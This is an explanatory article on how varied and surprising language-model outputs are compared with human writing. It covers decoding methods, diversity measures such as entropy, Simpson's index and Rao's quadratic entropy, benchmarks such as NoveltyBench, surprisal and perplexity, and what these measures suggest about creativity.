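# How varied and surprising language-model outputs are compared with human ones, and what this says about creativity

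## How does a language model come to give one answer rather than another?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models. People ask them both questions with one right answer and open questions, which have many acceptable answers, such as what to name a character, what to write an essay about, or how to use a brick in an unusual way. On open questions, the same model often gives much the same answer when a user asks again, and models from different companies often give similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 short open prompts to 105 language models, up to eight times each. When the prompt was "Name a fruit. Reply with one word only.", 83% of the answers were "apple", although any of several hundred fruits would have been correct.

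Researchers disagree about where this repetition comes from and whether it counts against a model's creativity. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how a model produces a word like "apple".

### From a prompt to a word

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models, so a short common word may be a single token while "rambutan" probably takes several. The model receives the prompt "Name a fruit" as a short sequence of tokens. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

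Strictly speaking, the model only assigns probabilities to the candidates for the next token. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) states that "neural language models are not inherently generative." A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one token from the distribution. The program adds that token to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next position with the extended text as its input. This repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Early picks strongly influence a long reply. Once the first line of a story has put a lighthouse keeper on a northern island, every later token depends on those details.

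The simplest decoding method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. But it may not find the most probable reply as a whole, and *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) treats it as an approximation to doing so. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation has 0.4, while another opening token has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a reply with a probability of 0.2, although the other opening leads to a reply with a probability of 0.36.

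Most systems instead draw the next token at random. In plain sampling, a token with a probability of 0.6 comes up in about six draws out of ten. A vocabulary also contains many tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each is very unlikely, but together they come up often enough to make the text erratic. Developers therefore adjust the distribution before the draw, most commonly with temperature and top-p.

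Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The definition in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) multiplies the logarithm of each probability by 1/T, where T is the temperature, after which the results need rescaling so that they add up to one again. That comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/T:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

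A made-up model has only three possible answers to "Name a fruit": apple with probability 0.6, mango with 0.3 and fig with 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Temperature | Apple | Mango | Fig | Chance that eight draws are all "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
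| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.25% |

The order of the three fruits stays the same at every temperature. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to apple and sampling turns into greedy decoding. As T rises, the three probabilities approach one third each, and in a real vocabulary nonsense tokens would also get a growing share. The last column shows that a clear favourite is not enough to produce eight identical answers reliably at a temperature of 1. Apple would need a probability of about 0.95 to be chosen all eight times in two trials out of three.

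Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens whatever the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says top-p has an advantage because keeping a fixed number can let in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and exclude reasonable options when it is flat.

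Temperature and top-p interact. With p at 0.95, the made-up model can still produce "fig" at a temperature of 1, because "apple" and "mango" together reach only 0.90. At a temperature of 0.5 they reach 0.98, so "fig" drops out. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which the word that drops out is in the wrong language. After the words "the quick brown", the Chinese word for "fox" has a more than 16% chance of coming next. At a temperature of 0.5 it falls outside the top-p set, which leaves only "fox", "dog" and "cube".

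Users often have less control than this suggests. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets developers set temperature from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. It recommends changing either temperature or top-p but not both, and warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores both settings. When Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of 0, answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Anthropic warns that even where the setting works, identical inputs at temperature 0 may produce different outputs. An experiment on one of these commercial models therefore measures the model together with whatever sampling its provider has chosen, and an outside researcher usually cannot separate the two.

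### Where the probabilities come from

Decoding only selects from a distribution. The distribution itself comes from training, which has two main phases.

In pretraining, developers give the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete. For example, a base model might well continue "Name a fruit" with "Name a vegetable", as if the text were a school worksheet.

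Everything after that is post-training, which usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer by training it on example instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning moves it towards responses that people, or other models, rate higher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, often on mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. The best-known method of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also uses rewards, which come from a model of human ratings.

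Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, went through all of these stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger version took about 47 days to train as a base model, on more than five trillion tokens, and about nine more days to post-train. They released the model from the end of each stage, so other researchers can ask it the same question before and after each one. However, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. The guide also notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so an answer has to come up in sampling before a reward can make it more common.

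Some versions of Olmo 3, like many current commercial models, write out a "thinking" trace before they answer. The sampling loop is the same, but the word "apple" then comes after many earlier draws, any of which could have made another fruit more likely.

Each stage of training changes the probabilities, so each can change how often the model answers "apple". Experiments on models like Olmo 3 can help show which stages narrow the answers and why.

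### What "variation" can mean

Suppose a user asks a model for five fruits and gets apple, mango, fig, pear and plum. That response contains variety, but if the model gives the same five fruits in every new conversation, there is no variety across its responses. Now suppose each of a hundred models always names one fruit, and no two models name the same one. No single model varies, but a user who asks several of them will get different fruits. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, finds that researchers call all of these "diversity", and distinguishes variation within a response from variation across responses, and variation within a model from variation between models.

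When models are compared with a group of people, most of the people answer once, and their answers differ mainly because the people themselves differ. One model sampled many times is an awkward match for such a group, because it is more like one person who answers the same question repeatedly with no memory of having heard it before. Taking one answer from each of many models gives a closer match, although the models may have learned from much the same text.

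Diversity is how much the answers to one prompt differ, and homogeneity is low diversity. Neither term means much unless the reader knows whether the answers come from one model, several models or a group of people. For example, the 83% for "apple" pools repeated runs of many models. It would be about the same if every model said "apple" in five runs out of six, or if 87 of the 105 models always said it and the other 18 never did. A user who got "apple" could get another fruit by asking again in the first case, but would have to switch to another model in the second.

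Dhingra argues that the value of diversity depends on the task, since a varied set of answers to a question about the capital of France contains errors, whereas someone brainstorming wants the answers to differ. The kind of difference also matters, because two programs can have very different code and do exactly the same thing.

### Diversity and surprise

Diversity is a property of a set, so a single answer cannot be diverse, though it can be surprising relative to what someone expected. For this reason, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score diversity and novelty separately in *CreativityPrism*, which combines eight existing tests of creativity into one evaluation of language models. They measure diversity by how widely a model's outputs range and novelty by how far an output departs from ordinary solutions, and they point out that a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

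In the census, Claude Fable 5 named mango as its fruit in all eight runs and gouda as its cheese in all eight, where other models usually name cheddar. Its answers to each question never varied, yet both differed from what one would expect given the other models' answers. Mango is only a modest departure, because it is the models' standard second choice after apple. It makes up 77% of the answers that are not "apple" and roughly 13% of all answers.

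Gemstones show the reverse. Across all the models, 30% of answers were diamond, 27% sapphire, 21% ruby and 14% emerald. This is one of the most diverse sets of answers in the census, yet none of the four stones is surprising. A change of wording removed most of this diversity. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone, 88% of the answers were diamond.

How surprising an answer is depends on the group it is compared with, just as the diversity of answers depends on the wording. In an older survey of American students, 14% gave "orange" as the first fruit that came to mind, but only 3 of 828 model answers (about 0.4%) were "orange".

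### The question about creativity

A common working definition of creativity is the capacity to produce things that are both new and valuable. Repetitive answers don't by themselves show that whoever or whatever produced them lacks this capacity, even though repeating an answer adds nothing new. A model could give the same brilliant and unheard-of answer in every conversation and have no diversity across its responses. Diversity isn't enough for creativity either, since a machine that printed random words would have a great deal of it and produce nothing of value. Repetition can also have several causes. The model may have learned to put nearly all its probability on one answer, a decoding setting may be hiding alternatives that are almost as probable, or the prompt may have an obvious reply that most people would give too. If a hundred models share one idea, it is not clear that any one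 of them is less creative because the others have it too.

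## How is the diversity of answers measured?

The 83% for "apple" measures homogeneity as the share of answers in a set that match the most common, or modal, answer. It doesn't measure variety among the other 17%, which could all be "mango" or could include a dozen fruits. Researchers have borrowed fuller measures from ecology, information theory and machine translation. These measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders, so whether one model is "more diverse" than another depends on the measure used. Surprisal is a separate measure of how unexpected a single answer is.

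### Counting answers and their shares

Suppose someone asks two models for a metaphor about time, twenty times each. Both models compare time to a river, a thief or a candle. Model A uses the river ten times (50%) and each of the others five times (25% each). Model B uses the river eighteen times (90%) and each of the others once (5% each).

Richness is the number of distinct answers, which is 3 for both models. But a user who asked Model B five times would probably get only the river answer.

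Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same, and for a given number of distinct answers it is highest when they are equally common. Model A has an entropy of 1.5 bits and Model B has about 0.57. Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert entropy, $H$, into the effective number of answers, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. With natural logarithms, the formula is $e^H$ and the result is the same. The effective number of metaphors is 2.8 for Model A and 1.5 for Model B.

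Simpson's index is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the model's distribution match:

$$D = \sum_i p_i^2$$

A higher $D$ means less diversity, so some authors report $1 - D$ or $1/D$ instead. The value $1/D$ is also a kind of effective number. Squaring the shares gives rare answers very little weight, so Model B scores lower on $1/D$ than on the effective number from entropy.

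| Measure | Model A (50/25/25) | Model B (90/5/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | 3 | 3 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.5 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Effective number of answers | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Simpson's index, $D$ | 0.375 | 0.815 |
| $1/D$ | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Distributions with different shapes can have similar effective numbers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that a value near two can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones. They collected metaphors for time from 15 models. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, but 85% compared time to a river and the rest were spread over ten other metaphors. The paper therefore reports the share of the most common answer alongside the effective number.

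All these measures require deciding when two answers are the same. That is easy for one-word replies, but two stories are almost never identical word for word, so exact matching would count a hundred retellings of one plot as a hundred different answers.

### Comparing the texts themselves

One way round this is to measure how much the texts overlap. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-n is the proportion of n-grams in a set that are different from one another:

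$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a set of answers divided by the total number of words, so it can score answers that share one idea higher than answers with different ideas. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express two ideas but use only five different words out of eight, which gives a score of 0.63. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" express the same idea but have no words in common, so they score 1.

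Another family of measures compares the answers in pairs. For $K$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the mean similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(s_i, s_j)$$

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) shows that any score of similarity between two sentences can be turned into a measure of a set's diversity by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. Self-BLEU measures the similarity among outputs with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on the short word sequences that two texts share, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity.

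Mean pairwise cosine similarity uses embeddings instead. A separate neural network, built to give similar texts similar lists of numbers, turns each answer into a list of hundreds of numbers. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In principle, "Hours flow like water" and "Time is a river" should therefore get a high similarity score.

Rao's quadratic entropy, also from ecology, combines the shares of the answers with the distances between them:

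$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

$Q$ is the average distance between two answers drawn at random. If "river", "thief" and "candle" are all 0.5 apart, Model A has a $Q$ of 0.31 and Model B has a $Q$ of 0.09. If "stream", which is 0.1 from "river" and 0.5 from "thief", replaces "candle", Model A's $Q$ drops to 0.21, but its richness, entropy and Simpson's index do not change. If every pair of different answers were 1 apart, $Q$ would equal $1 - D$.

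With embeddings, researchers can skip the grouping and treat every response as its own item. If the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, $Q$ is almost the same as one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity. They differ slightly because $Q$ also pairs each response with itself.

Effective rank measures something else. The embeddings of a set of answers form a cloud of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and effective rank estimates how many directions the cloud spreads in. A standard calculation finds the cloud's independent directions and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of them. The formula is then the one for the effective number of answers, with directions in place of answers:

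$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the points lie on one line, and 10 if they spread equally in ten directions. The formula uses only shares of the variance, so a small cloud of points and a large one of the same shape have the same effective rank.

### Within a model, between models and in the pool

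A single figure for a pool of models, such as the 83% for "apple", mixes variety within each model with variety between models. Ecologists separate the same two kinds of variety in nature, which Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate with two forests that contain the same 50 species. Every small plot in the first forest contains all 50, while each plot in the second contains only one species, which changes from plot to plot. The two forests are equally diverse as a whole, but a single plot is much more diverse in the first.

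Ecologists call the average diversity within a forest's plots alpha, the difference between plots beta, and the diversity of the whole forest gamma. The same terms can be applied to language models by treating each model as a plot. Suppose two models each answer "river" half the time and "thief" half the time, and the distance between the two answers is 0.5. The pooled $Q$ (gamma) is 0.25, and all of it is within the models (alpha). If one model always answered "river" and the other always "thief", the pooled $Q$ would still be 0.25, but all of it would be between the models (beta).

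With Rao's measure the parts add up exactly,

$$Q_\gamma = Q_\alpha + Q_\beta$$

provided that each model contributes the same number of answers and $Q_\beta$ is the variance of the models' average embeddings. Effective rank has no such rule. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, 50 times per topic. On average, $Q$ was 0.191 within a model and 0.341 in the pool. The difference of 0.150 means that about 44% of the measured diversity lay between models. Some of it may reflect each model's usual length and style more than its choice of metaphor, because embeddings respond to both.

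### Why the measures disagree

Two answers can differ in what they express or only in how they express it. Tevet and Berant call these content and form. In their example, someone arrives late and asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. A set of replies ranging from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" varies in both content and form, while a set of five ways to say "not much" varies only in form.

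To test measures of diversity, Tevet and Berant asked people to write five replies that were as different as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. They collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated how often each measure, with the best possible cut-off, correctly classified a set as varied or rephrased, compared with half the time for guessing.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word openings |
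|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n came last among the measures in this table on all three tasks. But in another test, where a language model wrote the replies at different temperatures, distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the wording. A researcher who validated measures only by turning up the temperature would therefore have chosen one that is poor at detecting new ideas. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also finds that measures of form agree little with measures of content, and that measures of content are more reliable.

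Text length can also distort diversity scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows this using the ratio of original to compressed file size, which is higher for more repetitive text. The ratio was 2.62 for news articles by journalists, which averaged 452 words, and 2.36 for GPT-4's summaries of those articles, which averaged 55 words, so the summaries looked more diverse. When the researchers cut all the texts to the length of the shortest summary, the order reversed, with 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for the summaries. They recommend always reporting length and warn that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

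Embeddings are sensitive to format too. In a pilot for the One-Word Census, Parikh measured how widely the embeddings of free-form answers were scattered. By this measure, the model ernie-4.5 had by far the most unusual content. Parikh then read the answers and found that the model's score came from wordiness and formatting. When restricted to one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models and gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

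Cosine similarity can also make the opposite error, rating different ideas as similar because they share a style. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor written in the same polished sentence pattern can be rated nearly as similar as two river metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each response to 15 prompts, then checked whether cosine similarity could predict which pairs of responses had the same idea. On a typical prompt, a pair with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

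Even two measures computed from the same embeddings can give opposite results. Time was the least diverse of Schaeffer and colleagues' twelve topics by mean pairwise cosine similarity within each model, but the second most diverse by effective rank. The answers cluster around the metaphor of time as a river, but the small differences between them vary along many dimensions. Cosine similarity gives the more useful ranking here if the question is whether a model has more than one metaphor.

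Counting ideas avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on how lists of ideas are counted and how broad the labels are. In the same collection, 132 of the 750 responses about time listed several metaphors, nearly always with an introduction such as "here are a few". These lists came from only five of the 15 models. Counting every metaphor in them raises the effective number from 1.86 to 6.23, although the river is by far the most common metaphor in both counts. The effective number falls if "ocean" and "tide" count as kinds of river, and no rule settles whether they should.

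Another approach is to remove style before measuring diversity. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, describes a method by Padmakumar and He in which a language model reduces each text to a list of key points. The lists are all in the same style, so differences between them should reflect content, but the result depends on the summarising model. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it riskier to ask a model to rate similarity directly, because models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

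### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. Five GPT-4o replies to a question about the best car of 2023 also count as one, because they all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in different words.

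The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which the researchers wrote 100 and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They judged by hand whether the two answers in each of 1,100 pairs counted as the same, and used 1,000 of the pairs to train a small language model as a classifier. Each model under test answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A program uses the classifier to compare each new answer with one random member of every existing group, puts it in the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The score, called distinct, is the number of groups. It is a form of richness with a better definition of which answers are the same. The count is noisy because the classifier makes mistakes. The researchers report its accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

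A second score, utility, brings in quality. It rests on an imaginary user who reads one answer and then, with probability $p$, asks for another. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8. Another model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives answer $i$ a quality $u_i$ from 1 to 10. An answer that belongs to an earlier group is worth nothing:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \, \text{new}_i \, p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

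Here $k$ is the number of answers, and $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 otherwise. A model that gave the same answer of quality 9 ten times would score about 2.0, as would a model that gave ten different answers of quality 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
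| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The figure before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family are often less diverse than smaller ones. The smallest Llama gives the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility, which also takes quality into account, is lower than the largest Llama's. The smallest Gemma has the highest utility of any model in the test. When only one answer counts, larger models do better, but their advantage shrinks as the imaginary user asks for more answers.

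The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models also come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size.

Newer evidence does not settle how model size affects diversity. In the census, the most common answer made up 64% of answers on average among 87 models from major laboratories and 56% among 18 others, mostly small or tuned to have a persona. That fits the claim that small models are more diverse, but Parikh notes that size, laboratory and post-training vary together in this collection. Removing the 17 small or fast models from the first group raised its figure only to 65%, which suggests that size matters little among the major laboratories' own models. The earlier *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) examined size separately. According to Ghods and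 colleagues, it found that vocabulary became more varied as models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while variety of meaning soon levelled off.

### What a usable measurement needs

A diversity score needs a definition of which answers form the set and what counts as one answer. Guo and colleagues take one output for each of thousands of prompts, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does the same for 500 articles. Such a score shows whether a model reuses phrases across tasks, but a model could do well on it and still give the same metaphor to every user who asks for one about time. Variety of vocabulary and variety of meaning also need separate measures, because their correlation was only −0.14 in Guo and colleagues' tests.

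Measuring diversity also requires repeated samples, with the same number from everyone being compared. Eight answers from the made-up Model B would contain 1.7 distinct metaphors on average, and fifty would contain 2.8. The census uses up to eight answers per model, NoveltyBench ten, and Schaeffer and colleagues fifty, so their raw counts of distinct answers are not comparable.

Similarity scores need a baseline because they have no natural zero point. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical cosine similarity of 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Researchers dispute the use of 0.8 as a threshold for convergence because it is far above the first figure but only modestly above the second. Testing whether models are less diverse than people requires a baseline of people's answers to the same prompts.

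The last requirement is a check on quality, because nearly every formula scores nonsense as diverse. When Tevet and Berant raised the temperature of a small story-writing model to 1.1, its endings to a story about a fire became more varied and included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." People tend to make the opposite mistake, rating a varied set as uniform when its answers are poor. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge quality first, then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. A quality check is especially important when comparing base models with trained assistants, because a base model's extra variety may include replies that do not answer the question.

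## How is the unexpectedness of an answer measured?

The usual measure of how unexpected a single answer is, called surprisal, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 p(a)$$

An answer that was certain has a surprisal of 0 bits. Each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so an answer with a probability of one half has 1 bit and an answer with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of the answers in a distribution, weighted by how often each one occurs.

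Applying the formula requires choosing whose probabilities to use. They can come from the model that gave the answer, other models, a human population or one reader.

### Surprising to whom?

In the One-Word Census, Parikh uses the other models as the reference. The surprisal of an answer $a$ is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of different answers that they or the scored model gave. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and infinite surprisal. Adding $V$ below the line keeps the probabilities summing to one. Statisticians call this add-one smoothing.

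The count leaves out the model's own answers, because repeating an odd answer could otherwise make it look normal. Suppose one model outputs "fig" eight times and no other model does. If there are 15 different answers in all, "fig" scores 9.7 bits with the model's own answers left out and about 6.5 bits with them included.

If a new model from outside the census names "orange" as its fruit, the answer's probability is (3 + 1)/(828 + 15), or 0.0047, given the census's 3 "orange" answers out of 828 and a $V$ of 15. Its surprisal is therefore 7.7 bits, and any $V$ from 5 to 30 gives the same result to one decimal place. Among the American students, 14% of whom said "orange", the same answer has a surprisal of only 2.8 bits. "Mango" makes up roughly 13% of all model answers, so its surprisal among models is about 3 bits, close to that of "orange" among the students.

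Comparing answers with general English gives yet another result. When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", so its surprisal is about 1.1 bits relative to other models' answers. But it is one of the rarer English words among the 122 different answers, so a user who sees it once may well think the model made an unusual choice.

A model's score in the census is the average surprisal of all its answers. A model can score high because its most frequent answers are unusual, or because its answers vary so widely that some are rare words. Parikh separates these cases by scoring only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. The score of WizardLM-2, an older open model, then drops from 3.04 bits to 1.95, while that of Claude Fable 5, which consistently answers "mango" and "gouda", barely changes, from 1.76 to 1.81.

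### From single answers to prose

Counting works for one-word answers, but almost every paragraph is unique. For longer text, researchers have a language model read the text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average the surprisal over the $n$ tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{\bar{s}}, \qquad \bar{s} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

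A perplexity of $k$ means that the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among $k$ equally likely tokens. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses perplexity as a stand-in for surprise. Papers that use natural logarithms and powers of $e$ get the same perplexity as those that use another base.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that good human writing is not the text to which a good model assigns the highest probability. They had GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, continue the openings of web documents with different decoding methods, generating 5,000 passages. They then compared the results with human text, using GPT-2 itself to do the scoring.

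| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 6.88 | 2.8 | 0.78% |
| Human | 12.38 | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.7 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 4.5 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding produced text that was far more probable than human text, and most of it got stuck in loops. GPT-2 raised the probability of a phrase each time the phrase appeared, so a loop sustained itself. Plain sampling produced incoherent text and an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. Holtzman and colleagues rejected the idea that their search had missed better text with an even higher probability, because human text was much less probable, token for token, than what the search had already found. People seldom write a long run of highly predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues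 conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and a writer who made every word predictable would tell the reader very little.

### Is model prose more predictable than human prose?

Results from greedy decoding don't represent current assistants well, because these usually sample. The more recent *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compares 28 models with human authors on two collections of stories, one from *The New Yorker* and one from writing workshops. Each model received a story up to a certain point, wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence, and then scored the surprisal of both. The authors' sentences had two to four times as much surprisal per token as the models' continuations.

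Most of this gap arises because the model's own probabilities are used to score both its text and the human text. For example, one writer might compare time to a river nine times out of ten and to a thief the tenth time, while another does the reverse. They are equally predictable, each with an entropy of 0.47 bits. But if surprise is measured against the first writer's habits, the second writer's metaphors average 3.0 bits, more than six times as much. The same happens with the roles swapped. Scoring with one source's probabilities raises the measured surprise of text from any other source, whether or not that text is less predictable in itself.

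Sui tested for this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score sentences from four other models. The human authors' sentences were still more surprising in every comparison, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. For *The New Yorker*, the median was 4.5 bits per token for the authors and between 4.0 and 4.4 for the models. Even this smaller gap may partly arise because the scoring model is also a trained assistant and may have writing patterns in common with the other four.

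Another of Sui's results held up better under the independent scorer. Sui measured how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence by scoring each sentence with and without the preceding text. Including that text lowered surprisal by 1.9 bits per token for the *New Yorker* authors and by 2.5 to 2.8 bits for the models, so the models' sentences follow more closely from what came before than the authors' do. When each model scored its own text, this gap was about a quarter larger for creative writing than for news or essays.

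In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite news articles in its own words with the same facts. They scored the 496 pairs with OPT-125M, a small model that predates ChatGPT, so that the scorer was neither the model that wrote the text nor an assistant. The rewrites averaged 6.5% lower surprisal than the originals, yet they used rarer words and scored 32% higher on a measure of varied vocabulary. A rare word can be predictable from the words before it, so a rich vocabulary does not show that a text is unpredictable. Because the facts were fixed, the study compares only phrasing and cannot show whether a model free to choose its subject would choose a more predictable one.

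File compression can check predictability without a language model, because predictable text contains more patterns and shrinks further. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that model text compresses more than human text on average and, unlike human text, becomes more compressible as documents get longer. Together, these studies make it likely that model prose is somewhat more predictable than human prose, but by far less than a factor of two to four.

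### Distance in meaning

Equally rare answers have the same surprisal, however much they differ in meaning. Psychologists who study creativity often want to know how far an idea is from the obvious one, so they use semantic distance, which is usually one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings.

The Divergent Association Task applies it to a list. A participant names ten nouns as different from each other as possible, and a program takes the first seven valid ones, so that a few misspellings do not spoil the result. Seven words form 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times the average distance:

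$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\right)$$

In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021), Olson, Nahas and colleagues asked 8,914 people to name unrelated words. Words further apart in meaning score higher, so "cat" and "thimble" score higher than "cat" and "dog". Scores can in theory run from 0 to 200, but people averaged about 77 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*. Scores correlate with those on older creativity tests, although Olson told Medical Xpress that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity" (*People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'*, 2021).

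The Alternate Uses Task is harder to score. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, gave people three minutes each to think of creative uses for a box and a rope. Four raters then scored every answer from 1, "not at all creative", to 5, "very creative". Some researchers also count the answers, which ignores quality, or score them using norms for how common each answer is, which is close to measuring surprisal with people as the reference. Raters disagree and get tired after thousands of answers, so Beaty and Johnson built a program that measures the semantic distance between the object and the proposed use. For an answer of several words, the program first adds or multiplies the embeddings of the separate words. Earlier work had found that adding them lowers the scores of longer, more detailed answers, even though the detail may be what makes an idea good.

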